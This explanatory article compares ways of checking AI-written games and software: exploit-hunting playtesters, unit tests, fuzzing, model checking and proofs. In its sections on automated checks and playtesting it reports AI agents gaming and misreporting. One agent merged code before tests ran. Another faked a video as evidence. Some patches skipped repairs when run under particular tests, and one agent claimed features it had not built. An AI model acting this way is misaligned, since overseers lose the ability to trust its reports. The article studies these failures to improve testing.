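# Using exploit-hunting playtesters to find bugs in AI-written software

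## What is exploit-hunting playtesting, and how else is AI-written software checked?

Exploit-hunting playtesting means having people try to break a program before its release. A playtester tries out a game or other interactive program early and reports on it. An exploit hunter is a playtester who tries to make the program fail, or to get more out of it than its makers intended. The terms come from games, where a player who finds a flaw in the rules wins more often, but the same approach works on a web shop's discount codes or a company's expenses form.

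The practice now has a new use in checking AI-written software. Language models write whole games and applications, often without anyone reading the code. Users then rely mostly on automated checks for protection. These are tests, analyses or proofs that a computer runs and evaluates without human review. In many cases, the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests.

### How an AI agent writes a program

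A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it create files, run commands and, in many set-ups, open the program in a browser and take screenshots. Someone types a request in ordinary language, and the agent plans, writes code and runs it. It then reads the error messages, fixes what failed and runs the code again, until it judges the request fulfilled or runs out of budget.

For a large program, this can take hours. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave agents written descriptions of 108 games, most of them simplified from commercial titles, and an empty folder to build each one in. They tried four pairings of a model with agent software. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours and between 692 and 1,067 tool calls, depending on the pairing, and the longest run called the model 14,407 times. The agents also checked their work in different ways. About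 63% of the debugging commands from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, were for type checks and small isolated tests, which don't render the game. The two OpenAI models used around 90% of theirs to build the full game, test its parts together and run it in a browser.

"Vibe coding" is the popular name for working this way, and people use it loosely. *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026) defines it as creating software by describing it to AI tools in plain English. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term more strictly, to mean never looking at the code at all (*The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison, 2026). In this sense, a professional who has an agent draft code, then reads it and takes responsibility for it, is doing AI-assisted programming rather than vibe coding. The strict sense is the important one for testing, because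 a person then examines only the program's behaviour.

Careful programmers can also end up not reviewing code thoroughly when there is too much of it. Rick Brewster, who has worked on the image editor Paint.NET for over 20 years, had Claude write a replacement for a Windows graphics component. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Brewster calls most of the result vibe coded, meaning that nobody has reviewed it thoroughly: "I cannot possibly review 180,000 lines of code". The rest of Paint.NET has about 700,000 lines.

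### AI-written games by late 2026

In July 2026 the results were still patchy. For *Vibe Coded Games Experiments*, Sweigart (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write familiar small games such as Tetris, Snake and Solitaire. Some worked and others failed altogether. Sweigart would not have paid 99 cents for any of them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Five weeks later, Willison had four vibe-coded games that he was surprised to find fun to play. Tree Appreciator, a spot-the-difference puzzle with two computer-generated trees, came from a single prompt. Emberwick began as a demonstration of a fantasy village, and hills, tunnels and a sleeping troll were added as he asked for them. Battle Drones is a strategy game in which nearby devices can use sound to keep a shared match in sync. It became enjoyable after he told the model to "Make it a LOT more fun". The fourth game is Pumpkin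 Farmer. Models had been able to make things that looked like games for some time, but the quality of the design seemed new to Willison. This is one enthusiast's taste, and he did no systematic comparison, though he had met several people with similar experiences.

The games press mostly covered a different subject, unofficial copies of commercial games. Parker (2026), in *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche*, links the Opus 5.5 release to a surge in unofficial browser versions, which people make by having the model recover readable source code from the published program. Publishers were responding with takedown notices. Luke Dicken, who headed artificial intelligence at the publisher Take-Two until April, told Parker that the industry had to take the surge seriously and would probably respond with more intrusive copy protection and more streaming. On November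 1, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that Anthropic's coding agent had begun refusing such work, even when it was commissioned. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, the company later softened the rule, and Claude now offers to build an original game in the same genre.

That shift also affects testing, because testers can compare a copied game with the original, but they can check a new game only against what its designer had in mind.

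Benchmarks give a less favorable picture than enthusiasts do, partly because they check the whole game against a list. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models one request for each of 97 browser games. Claude Opus 5 came first with 79.7 out of 100, scoring 94.4 on the features each game needed and 72.0 on extra content. Some features were present in the code but did not work properly when the game ran. These made up 5.3% of checked game events across all models (2,293 of 43,081) and 0.9% for Opus 5. In Bai and colleagues' harder task, the best of the four pairings scored 64.7 out of 100 for doing what the description asked. The two studies used different tasks and marking, so their scores are not directly comparable, and neither study tested Opus 5.5.

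### One faulty shop and the people who might test it

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a card game in which the player fights monsters with a deck of ten cards, draws five each turn, and visits a shop between fights. The request includes this rule: "On each shop visit the player may remove one card from the deck, free of charge." Removing weak cards makes the deck much stronger. If five of the ten cards are strong, a hand has 2.5 strong cards on average. Once the five weak cards are gone, every hand has five.

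The agent writes the shop so that opening it switches on a "remove a card" button, and removing a card switches the button off. It also writes a unit test, a small program that runs one piece of the code and compares the result with an expected value. The test opens the shop, removes a card, and checks that nine are left and that it can't remove another. The test passes. But the player can look at the map from inside the shop, and closing the map opens the shop again, which switches the button back on.

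A bug is a fault that makes a program behave differently from how its makers intended. Whether a human tester finds one depends largely on what the tester is trying to do.

An ordinary playtester checks whether the game is fun and clear. She removes her worst card, buys a potion and leaves. Even if she looks at the map, comes back and sees the button still lit, she may not press it, because she has read that she gets one removal. She will report that the third boss is dull. Real playtests of AI-written games produce similar feedback. *Escape from Earth* (Salge, 2026) describes a strategy game that Opus 5.5 built in 17 minutes from a three-page idea written in 2005. A friend played it through while Salge watched, and both concluded that it was too easy and had too little conflict. In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026), the family tried a new beat 'em up. One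 nephew missed a "Hulk Smash" move, and the other insisted that his own weapon be the strongest. Designers need such reports, and no automated test would have produced them, but they have little to do with whether players can break the game's rules.

In scripted quality assurance, a tester follows a list of steps to check that each listed feature works. For example, the tester removes a card and checks that the deck shrinks by one, then tries to remove a second card and checks that the shop refuses. Both checks pass. The tester will also notice a missing picture or a garbled label, which the unit test cannot detect, but the list includes only the steps its author thought of.

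An exploit is a sequence of permitted actions that turns a bug or a gap in the rules to the user's advantage. An exploit hunter decides what advantage would be worth having, then looks for a way to get it. Suppose a card game's shop is meant to let a player remove only one card from his deck. The hunter wants to remove a second, so he tries clicking the button twice very fast, saving and reloading the game, cancelling halfway through, and opening the map and coming back. The last one works, and he repeats it until he has only five strong cards left and can easily win the rest of the game. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered a similar problem when it played an AI-written card game whose shop allowed two removals.

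Bugs and exploits overlap, but some bugs help nobody, such as a crash when a player's name is very long. A combination of cards that wins every fight may be an exploit even if the code does what the designer asked for. The shop falls between these cases because the designer wrote "visit" in the request without specifying whether looking at the map ends one. The designer could answer that immediately if asked. A specification, the statement of what a program should do, is often only partly written down, with the rest in somebody's head.

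Every test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. The unit test's oracle is a pair of expected results that the agent wrote down. The scripted tester's oracle is the sheet, and the ordinary player's is her own enjoyment or confusion. The exploit hunter relies on a suspicion that the game is giving out more than it should. That works where nobody has written down a rule, but it also produces false alarms, because some generous-looking features are deliberate.

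The passing test shows how code coverage and state coverage can differ. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes. It is 100% for the card-removal code, because the test ran every line. State coverage is the share of the situations a program can be in that testing has reached. Two yes-or-no facts about the shop, whether the player has removed a card and whether the player has opened the map, give four possible situations, and the test reached two of them. Even two out of four overstates the test's coverage, because these facts don't record order, and the fault appears only if the player opens the map after removing a card. No one can list every situation in a whole game, since just thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion combinations.

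Suppose the hunter reports the trick and the agent repairs the shop, but the campfire, where the player may improve one card per rest, has the same fault and nobody tried the trick there. If the fault is still there when checking and fixing end, it is a residual bug. The residual bug rate is the number of such bugs per unit of size, such as per thousand lines of code or per feature.

### The other ways to look for the same fault

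A developer with a limited budget can spend it on several other checks, and most projects use more than one.

- Unit tests, like the one above, check small pieces of a program against expected values. They cost almost nothing to repeat, so they are good at catching an old fault that a later change brings back.
- Static analysis examines code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a line that would try to add a card to a number. It has no view on how many cards a shop should remove unless somebody turns that rule into a check.
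- Fuzzing runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes or broken rules. A fuzzer pressing random buttons would soon remove two cards, and would report it only if someone had supplied the rule.
- In formal proof, a person or a model states a property in mathematical language and a computer verifies a proof that the program has it in every situation the proof covers. Here the author would have to define "visit" first, which might well expose the problem.
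- In code review, a person or a second model reads the code. A careful reader could spot that reopening the shop resets the button. OpenAI's Rohan Varma told Mims in May that engineers can have Codex, the company's coding agent, check AI-written code, but that for critical systems human engineers remain responsible for the review.
- AI testers operate the program much as a user would, or write a bot that does.

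Agents already do this kind of testing when they build games. Claude Fable 5.2 made most of Toumbourou's game overnight, and as it worked it wrote a bot, ran it through all twelve stages in a browser without a visible window, and checked the screenshots for problems. An agent can still miss obvious bugs when it reviews screenshots. In August, Willison (2026) had Codex build a game about thieving raccoons, which took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at list prices. Codex reviewed screenshots as it went but still delivered raccoons with a giant eyeball floating over each head. Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them, then told Codex to fix the problem.

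A developer can also skip much of the testing before release and fix faults as users encounter them. Spawn, an online world that players reshape by typing requests, relies heavily on this approach, so its players are in effect its testers. Willison quotes its developer, Jacob Sansbury, describing agents that release new code to players every hour, read every error message and bug report, and can withdraw a broken change in 30 seconds. Willison thought this was working surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining it for software where faults do more harm.

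## Why can software pass every automated check and still be wrong?

An automated check's oracle, its definition of correct behaviour, may be wrong or missing. The check may never reach the situation where the program fails. The check and the program may also be based on the same misunderstanding of the request. The card shop's unit test had at least the first two weaknesses, because nobody had defined a "visit" and the test never opened the map.

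### A check needs a statement of right behaviour

Researchers call the first difficulty the oracle problem, an oracle being a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if no oracle exists for them, or if finding the right answer some other way would take too much work. In a card game, for example, nobody can say offhand how much damage a shuffled deck should have dealt after forty turns, although anyone can say that the total should not be negative.

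In a 2015 survey, Earl Barr and colleagues sorted oracles by where they come from. A specification is the most direct source. Testers can also derive an oracle from related material, such as an older version of the program or another program that does the same job. Some expectations apply to nearly all software and need no document, above all that it shouldn't crash. When none of these is enough, a person has to judge whether the program behaved correctly. An AI-written game often starts from a few sentences and has no older version, so the expectations that apply to nearly all software are the easiest to check automatically.

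The validator in *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works mostly at that level. The system writes browser games and improves them over several versions. Before scoring a game, it scans the code for faults such as unbalanced brackets or a main loop that is defined but never called, which takes under ten milliseconds. If browser automation is available, it also loads the game in a browser without a visible window, sends a few inputs, and checks that something appears on the screen and that no errors reach the console. A game that fails loses half its score. These checks are useful because models often write games that look fine as code but don't run. The card shop would pass them all, since it loads, draws and responds to clicks.

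*GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the rules from each game's written description. A model extracts short testable claims, each with a starting situation, a few actions and an expected result. For the shop, one claim might start with a player who has removed one card and has nine left. The player tries to remove another, and the deck should still have nine. The system edits the running game's internal values to create the starting situation, so nobody has to play to that point. It then performs the actions, and a model judges the screenshots and logs.

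The researchers tried this on 100 games that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Three expert players voted on which items in each game's description the game satisfied, and the best version of the verifier matched their verdicts 92.2% of the time. An agent that had to play the game and give a verdict on every item matched them 58.8% of the time and took about two hours, compared with seven minutes for the verifier.

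The 92.2% figure overstates how well the verifier finds bugs, because most items in these games were fine. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the players judged about 19% of items faulty, and that the verifier passed roughly two in five of those. These estimates are approximate because they treat averages over five runs as one pool. Jia and colleagues state that a pass means only that no executed check exposed a violation, and that the extracted list of rules may be incomplete. The verifier would miss the map trick unless the model extracting the rules included one that covered opening the map.

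Experienced programmers don't reliably write good oracles either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, 731 programming tasks drawn from the history of real projects, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details that the task never mentioned. Others checked too little of the requested feature and accepted incomplete work. Engineers chose insufficient checking as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI-assisted review chose it for only 4.1%. Many of these tests had worked well enough for their original purpose, which was to check one particular change by one developer.

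### Coverage counts the lines that ran

Teams often fall back on code coverage, because a computer can measure it exactly. As with the card shop, a test can run every line and never reach the situation that fails. It can also run a line without checking anything useful about the result.

In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes planted small artificial faults in five Java programs and counted how many each of 31,000 test suites caught. Larger suites tend to run more lines and catch more faults, so coverage (the share of the code a suite runs) and fault detection would rise together even if coverage itself meant little. *Silent Success* (2026) recounts that, after allowing for suite size, the researchers found a low to moderate correlation between the two and concluded that coverage should not be used as a quality target.

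In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the exercise with 101,123 tests from 11 models and added real bugs from open-source Java projects. If the code was correct when the model wrote the tests, models whose tests covered more branches also caught more real bugs. The correlation across models was 0.86, but it rests on only 13 data points, and among suites from a single model it was typically below 0.2. If the code already contained the bug, coverage had little relation to whether the tests found it.

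When a model derives tests from correct code, the tests record correct behaviour, so higher coverage makes them more likely to catch a later change that breaks something. But if the code is already faulty, the tests may record the fault as expected behaviour. A game that an agent has just finished usually has faults, so high coverage is little reassurance that it works.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage because it shows a developer which code no test has reached. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app in which people search for an album, write something about it and post the result. Claude had written 154 tests that used the app as a user would, but none of them posted anything. Eleven tests in the file for posts confirmed that various pages appeared. Other tests needed posts to like or bookmark, and got them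 from a helper that called the server directly. Claude tended to write tests for whatever it had just built, and it had built posting weeks earlier. When Meiklejohn had Claude measure coverage, 263 server functions had none.

Software can also appear to pass a check that never ran. Meiklejohn caught Claude merging code in the few seconds before the project's automated tests registered as required, so the changes went in before any check had passed or failed. *Silent Success* collects nine cases in which a weak result was mistaken for a stronger one, including a release gate that approved software based on checks it had not run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the problem.

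An AI agent may even fake the evidence. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls asking Codex to prove which code change had introduced a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

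### When the code and the tests repeat one mistake

Suppose a request contains 100 requirements, and the model that writes the code misreads 10 of them. If the tests also misread 10% of requirements, but independently, they will repeat the code's mistake on about one of those 10, and one fault slips through. If the tests repeat 80% of the code's misreadings, eight slip through. The general rule is

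P(fault slips through) = P(code misreads) × P(tests repeat it, given that the code misread)

which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% in the first case and 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% in the second.

In this invented example, independent tests would disagree with the code on 18 requirements, nine where the code is wrong and nine where the tests are. Tests that also misread 10 requirements, but share most of the code's misreadings, would disagree on only four. The second project would have a much cleaner test report despite having eight times as many hidden faults.

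Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical systems safe by running several separately written programs and using the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test inputs through 27 versions of one program, each written by a different programmer. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Those programmers were at least different people at two universities, so code and tests written by one model in one conversation are likely to be much less independent.

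Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They collected wrong solutions to Python tasks from five models and had models write tests for them. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty code, and 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, and asking the model to reason step by step did not close the gap. Line coverage was mostly above 95% in every arrangement.

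Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did, but detected it more often. This suggests that the difference in detection came more from the expected results than from the choice of inputs. Both detection rates are low partly by design, since the researchers kept the hardest-to-detect faulty solution for each task. Most of the models were also small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference between the two rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

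The same three researchers who studied coverage give an example of this copying. Java can hold the text "abc" in more than one kind of object. A comparison function was supposed to treat objects holding the same text as equal, but a bug made it return "not equal" if their kinds differed. A model that read the buggy function wrote a test that required the objects to be unequal. Given the corrected function, the same model wrote a test that required them to be equal. In Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code treated the bug as correct behavior, and 2.98% exposed it. When the models worked from corrected code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%.

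Greater ability didn't stop the models from endorsing the bug. Those that reason at length before answering endorsed it more often than the others (4.61% versus 2.94%), perhaps because they followed the faulty logic more closely. All of them are at least a generation behind the models of late 2026, so the rates may have changed.

As a simple remedy, the researchers had the model describe what each function appeared to be for, then hid the code and had it write tests from that description alone. On average, this raised the number of buggy functions caught from 45 to 73 out of 318. The tests still missed more than three quarters of them, and some of the descriptions treated the bug as intended behavior.

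Using a second model to review the first runs into the same limit. *VSpector* (2026) presents a system that compares processor designs with their written specifications. The detector flagged 1,083 possible violations, and an audit that rechecked them against the specification and the design rejected 866. Of the remaining 217, 148 were real and came from 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them new. The other 69 were false alarms that passed the audit because the reviewers misread the text or the design in the same way as the detector. A second review is clearly worthwhile, but the mistakes that remain after it are mostly ones that the detector and the reviewer both make.

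### What tests written by models catch

Existing tests can accept wrong fixes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied tasks that ask for a fix to an open-source project and have a known correct fix for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 found a fix that passed the existing tests but behaved differently from the correct one on 11 of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on about 28. One of these patches checked which function was calling it and skipped the repair if the caller was one of two particular tests.

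Rajan then had a model write extra tests to reject the wrong fixes. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix because of simple mistakes, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. In one run, a model that judged the tests by reading them counted 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Rajan's own pipeline also went wrong without showing an error message. After a results file changed, several runs aimed their tests at 20 wrong fixes, 19 of which no longer matched the ones Rajan had verified.

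Eight tasks is a small sample, and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the tests, was well behind the best models by the time Rajan revised the paper in November 2026. A test that fails on correct code is also less dangerous than one that approves a bug, because running it on the correct fix shows the error immediately. By using newer models and discarding tests that failed on the correct fix, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. So models can write good tests if there is a reliable way to filter out the bad ones, but a new game has no known correct version to run the tests on.

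The most favourable result for LLM-written tests comes from *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). On 29 real bugs from Python projects, tests from Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 (69%) and the projects' existing tests caught 5 (17.2%). But the researchers gave the model both the bug descriptions and the code changes that fixed the bugs, whereas developers had written the existing tests before the bugs were found or without reference to them. Existing tests are also likely to do badly on such a sample, because developers usually fix a bug that their tests catch before it enters the project's history.

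This is good evidence for having a model write a test once somebody has found a bug, so that a later change can't bring it back unnoticed. It isn't much evidence that a model can find the bug, and Vathana and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear without the bug's details. Partial details don't seem to be enough. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs that triggered the faults and a plain statement of the intended behaviour, but their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

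| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Faults caught | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code, in the same conversation | About 14% | Konstantinou and colleagues |
| The task description alone | 25% | Konstantinou and colleagues |
| Inputs that trigger the fault, and a description of intended behaviour | At most about 30% | *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* |
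| Details of the bug and its fix | 69% | Vathana and colleagues |

The studies used different models and different bugs, so the exact distances between the rows mean little.

### Random tests against stated rules

The case for automation is much stronger than these examples suggest, because tests aren't limited to checking one input against one expected answer. Fuzzing becomes far more useful once somebody writes down an invariant, a rule that must always hold.

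In a game where selling items is the only way to get coins, the invariant is that coins never rise without a sale. The fuzzer presses a random button and compares the coin count before and after. If the count rose without a sale, it saves the list of presses so a developer can replay them. Nobody has to guess which sequence will break the rule or work out how many coins the player should have.

Random button presses produce short sequences quickly but rarely produce long ones. With eight buttons, a particular sequence of four presses, such as "remove, open map, close map, remove", comes up once in 4,096 attempts on average. At a thousand attempts a second, that takes about four seconds. A particular sequence of twelve presses comes up once in 69 billion attempts, which would take more than two years at the same rate. Practical fuzzers improve on this by favouring inputs that reach new parts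 of the program, or by starting from situations that somebody thinks are risky.

Luu bases the argument for this kind of testing on a decade at Centaur, a small company that designed Intel-compatible processors. In 2013 it had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests constantly. Some 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests. The rest reran old tests that had once found a bug, and the full set of old tests took three months to run. Designers ran a ten-minute selection of them before submitting a change. The company had no unit tests and hardly any handwritten ones, and colleagues reviewed code only when someone wanted a second opinion on something tricky. By Luu's account, it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

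Luu estimates that the rate per head is perhaps a thousand times as high at companies that rely on human review. Luu is comfortable shipping agent-written code that no person has read if it has been tested heavily enough.

The account is one engineer's recollection and includes no published count of bugs. It also gives weaker support for doing without people than it first appears to, because the company employed one test engineer for every designer and, by Luu's estimate, put 55% of its effort into testing. People decided what to vary and which failures were real. A processor designer also has an unusually good oracle, because the instruction set has a detailed manual and a competitor's chip runs the same programs. Luu has heard many arguments that hardware is different but gives them little weight, having since used the method successfully on every kind of software that someone said it wouldn't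 suit. Even so, a fuzzer has less to check results against if the designer hasn't written down the rules.

Models make fuzzing much easier to start. Luu reports that a model-written fuzzer finds real and often serious bugs within minutes in most projects, and that fuzzing usually finds more bugs, with fewer false alarms, than asking a model to look for them. But Luu also found the fuzzers bad at varying inputs in ways likely to cause trouble and at combining those variations. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, found models "painfully bad" at the what-if-I-do-this thinking that people use to write tests that find bugs. Luu's judgement of the fuzzers dates from June 2026, before the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and may already be too harsh.

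### What a proof guarantees

Some methods, such as model checking, search exhaustively, whereas fuzzing samples. A model checker works through the situations allowed by a simplified description of a program, looking for one that breaks a rule. Writing the description used to require a specialist, but *Specula* (2026) reports on AI agents that write it, mainly for systems that run many processes at once. The agents found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them through model checking. The researchers had reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68.

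*FM-Agent* (2026) has models reason through code one piece at a time, working out what must be true after a piece runs if certain things were true before it. This found 522 new bugs in four systems, including 339 in a compiler called CCC. A simpler method found 57 in CCC; it just asked models whether the code met its specification, though it also differed in other ways. These results are evidence against the general claim that automation finds only shallow bugs.

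A machine-checked proof offers the strongest guarantee. In early 2026 the mathematician Kim Morrison and Claude Code spent two months on lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reproduces the library's main theorem, that compressing any input smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Testing could never establish this, because there are 2^800 possible files of 100 bytes alone.

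But the theorem doesn't guarantee small files or quick results. A compressor that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, and so would one that took a week over each file. Anyone who wants either property has to state and check it separately.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break the library with a fuzzer. In 105 million runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors. The fuzzer did find two bugs, both outside the proofs according to the post. One was in a part that nobody had verified, and it let an attacker make the program unusable. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

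In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proved parts. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

When AI agents write the proofs, more of the risk shifts to the specification. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026), agents built verified programs that check the output of other software. Independent reviewers found defects in specifications and trusted code that the agents' tests had missed, as well as some defects in the published standards. The researchers built two checkers for each file format so that an error in one would show up as a disagreement between them. They warn that this doesn't make the checkers' errors independent, the same problem Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs.

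The proof checker can have bugs too. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, and both Lean and a separate checker accepted it. Three days later a programmer traced it to a bug in Lean's core, according to an advisory on the security site Openwall (2026). Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a false proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a bug that the next version fixes. Proofs that don't depend on such a bug are unaffected, but agents can look for one. In Rajan's audit, a model told to cheat got Lean to accept a proof by disabling the check that should have rejected it.

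For the card shop, the outcome would depend on how someone defines a visit. If the theorem allows one removal since the shop screen last opened, the faulty program satisfies it, and the computer will certify the program. If the theorem allows one removal since the player last finished a fight, the proof will fail, and the failed attempt will show where the bug is. Both definitions are mathematically valid, and only the designer knows which one is right.

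The methods leave different faults behind, as four possible bugs or exploits in such a game illustrate.

| Fault | What could catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A player's name of 300 characters crashes the game | Fuzzing for crashes | Unit tests with ordinary names |
| Cancelling a sale returns the item but leaves the coins | Fuzzing or proof, given the rule about coins | Fuzzing for crashes alone; a check that the game loads and draws |
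| Looking at the map allows a second removal | Fuzzing or proof, given the right definition of a visit | Tests from a model that misread "visit" |
| Two cards together win every fight, and the written rules allow it | Bots that play many fights, given a limit on how often a deck may win | Any check against the written rules |

The last is the hardest to catch automatically because the code does what the designer asked for. A designer could decide in advance that no deck should win more than 95% of its fights, but the bots would still have to find those two cards and play them well.

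## What do people who try to break a program find that automated checks miss?

In the best-documented case, a researcher at METR had Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, then played the results. In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower and fights monsters with a deck of cards that changes along the way. In Balatro, the player scores poker hands, and special cards called jokers change the scoring. The agent had to make both playable as text in a terminal, with one character and one starting deck, and could leave out features such as saved games. The researcher expected it to fail, but it produced mostly playable versions for about $20 and $6. The researcher estimated that writing either by hand to the same standard would have taken 2 to 8 weeks.

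The researcher played each game for around two hours and published a list of faults in March 2026. They fall into four groups, with these examples:

| Kind of fault | Slay the Spire | Balatro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rules | Slime monsters split at the wrong time | The Death card copies a card's rank but not its other properties |
| Missing content | Many events and some potions | The Fool card does nothing |
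| Interface faults | The map doesn't make clear which places connect | Players can't read some joker descriptions in full |
| Exploitable gaps | The shop removes two cards in one visit | The shop sells two vouchers per ante |

In Balatro, an ante is one stage of the game, and a voucher is an upgrade that lasts for the rest of the run. The shop should sell only one voucher per ante.

Only the faults in the last row clearly help the player. In both, the agent built a feature but left out its limit. A missing limit is easy to overlook because the feature works for anyone who wouldn't have exceeded the limit.

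The researcher found both gaps without trying to break the games, but loved the originals and could compare the copies with them. For example, the AI-written Slay the Spire shop sold six cards, while the original sells seven. In a new game, nobody could have recognised that as a fault. A second card removal would look more suspicious because removing cards is so valuable.

Deciding which faults were the agent's took judgement, even with the originals for comparison. Skipping a round in Balatro should earn a reward, but in the agent's version it did nothing. The researcher mostly blamed the request, which had never mentioned the rewards. A check based on the request would not have flagged the missing reward, but a tester who knew Balatro and hadn't seen the request would have reported it as a bug.

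In July the researcher examined the Slay the Spire game more closely and found moderate problems that hadn't been obvious in March. Most were problems that take a while to surface, or that only close examination or an experienced player would reveal. The researcher's impression is that AI work in general often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, while a first look is a much better guide to the quality of a person's work. If that is right, ten minutes of play is a poor way to decide whether an AI-written game needs a longer test. An agent may write a tidy opening and still get the final boss wrong, so a tidy opening is weaker evidence of care later in the game than it would be from a human programmer.

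All this evidence comes from one person, who had no scoring rubric, used cheats to reach the final boss sooner and found some of the faults with Claude Code's help. METR hired no exploit hunters. It also reports no automated checks on either game, so it is unclear which faults a good set of tests would have caught. Some look easy to test for. For example, a few lines of code could check that a player buys no more than one voucher per ante, once somebody had written down that rule.

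### Features that pass their tests and fail in play

In a small study, unit tests and human play gave conflicting results for the same AI-written code. For *An Exploratory Case Study of LLM-Assisted Refactoring and Gameplay Feature Generation*, Wunderlich, Kleffmann and Lempert (2026) had GPT-4o make six changes to an endless runner, a game in which a character runs through a scrolling landscape and dodges obstacles. Three changes reorganised existing code and three added features. A change counted as successful only if it met its requirement, passed the unit tests and behaved correctly when somebody played the game.

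All three reorganisations succeeded after three to seven rounds of prompting and checking, but only one of the new features succeeded. One failed feature was meant to let the character jump onto a moving car and ride it. After six rounds it passed every unit test, but in the running game the character still died or moved wrongly when landing on a car. The other, a power-up that shrank the character, also passed its tests, but the change of size interfered with jumping, sliding and weapons.

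A unit test might place the character just above a car, run the landing code and confirm that the character is now standing on the roof. In the full game, touching a car normally ends the run, and that older rule is still active when the new landing code runs. A test of the landing code alone would miss the conflict because it doesn't run both rules together.

GPT-4o wrote the tests for each feature before it wrote the feature, so the tests couldn't have copied a mistake from finished code, which was the main danger in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. The tests still missed both faults. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers ran each task only once, on a small game of their own. Anyone who jumped onto a car would also have seen the car fault. The study is a good argument for running the whole game before accepting a feature. An agent that plays its own game in a browser might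 have caught the car fault too.

A professional tester had a similar experience with Claude, described in Evil Tester's *Using Free Claude.ai chat interface to Vibe Code a Browser Javascript Game* (2025). Claude reported that it had added a game-over screen when it hadn't, and described versions as finished when they displayed nothing. The tester caught these failures by trying the game after every change.

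### How people recognise a bug that nobody described

In *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012) filmed eight professionals at work to find out how testers notice that something is wrong. In exploratory testing, the tester has no script and chooses each test based on what the last one revealed. The testers thought aloud through 12 sessions, mostly on engineering software, and recognised 88 distinct failures. The researchers sorted these failures by the main kind of knowledge needed to recognise each one.

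Testers needed only general experience with software to spot 27 of the problems, which included crashes, typing errors and tables that ran off the page. To spot another 20, they had to know the users' work. For example, one program produced control files for machines that make steel parts, and the tester saw immediately that it was also producing them for concrete parts. To spot the remaining 41, testers had to know the program itself, such as how it used to behave or how its features affected one another.

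Detecting about 70% of the failures required knowledge of the product or its users. The testers were relying partly on unwritten requirements, some of which became explicit only when the program violated them. One tester said of a filter that selected parts by the wrong number, "In principle the filtering works technically correctly, but not as desired."

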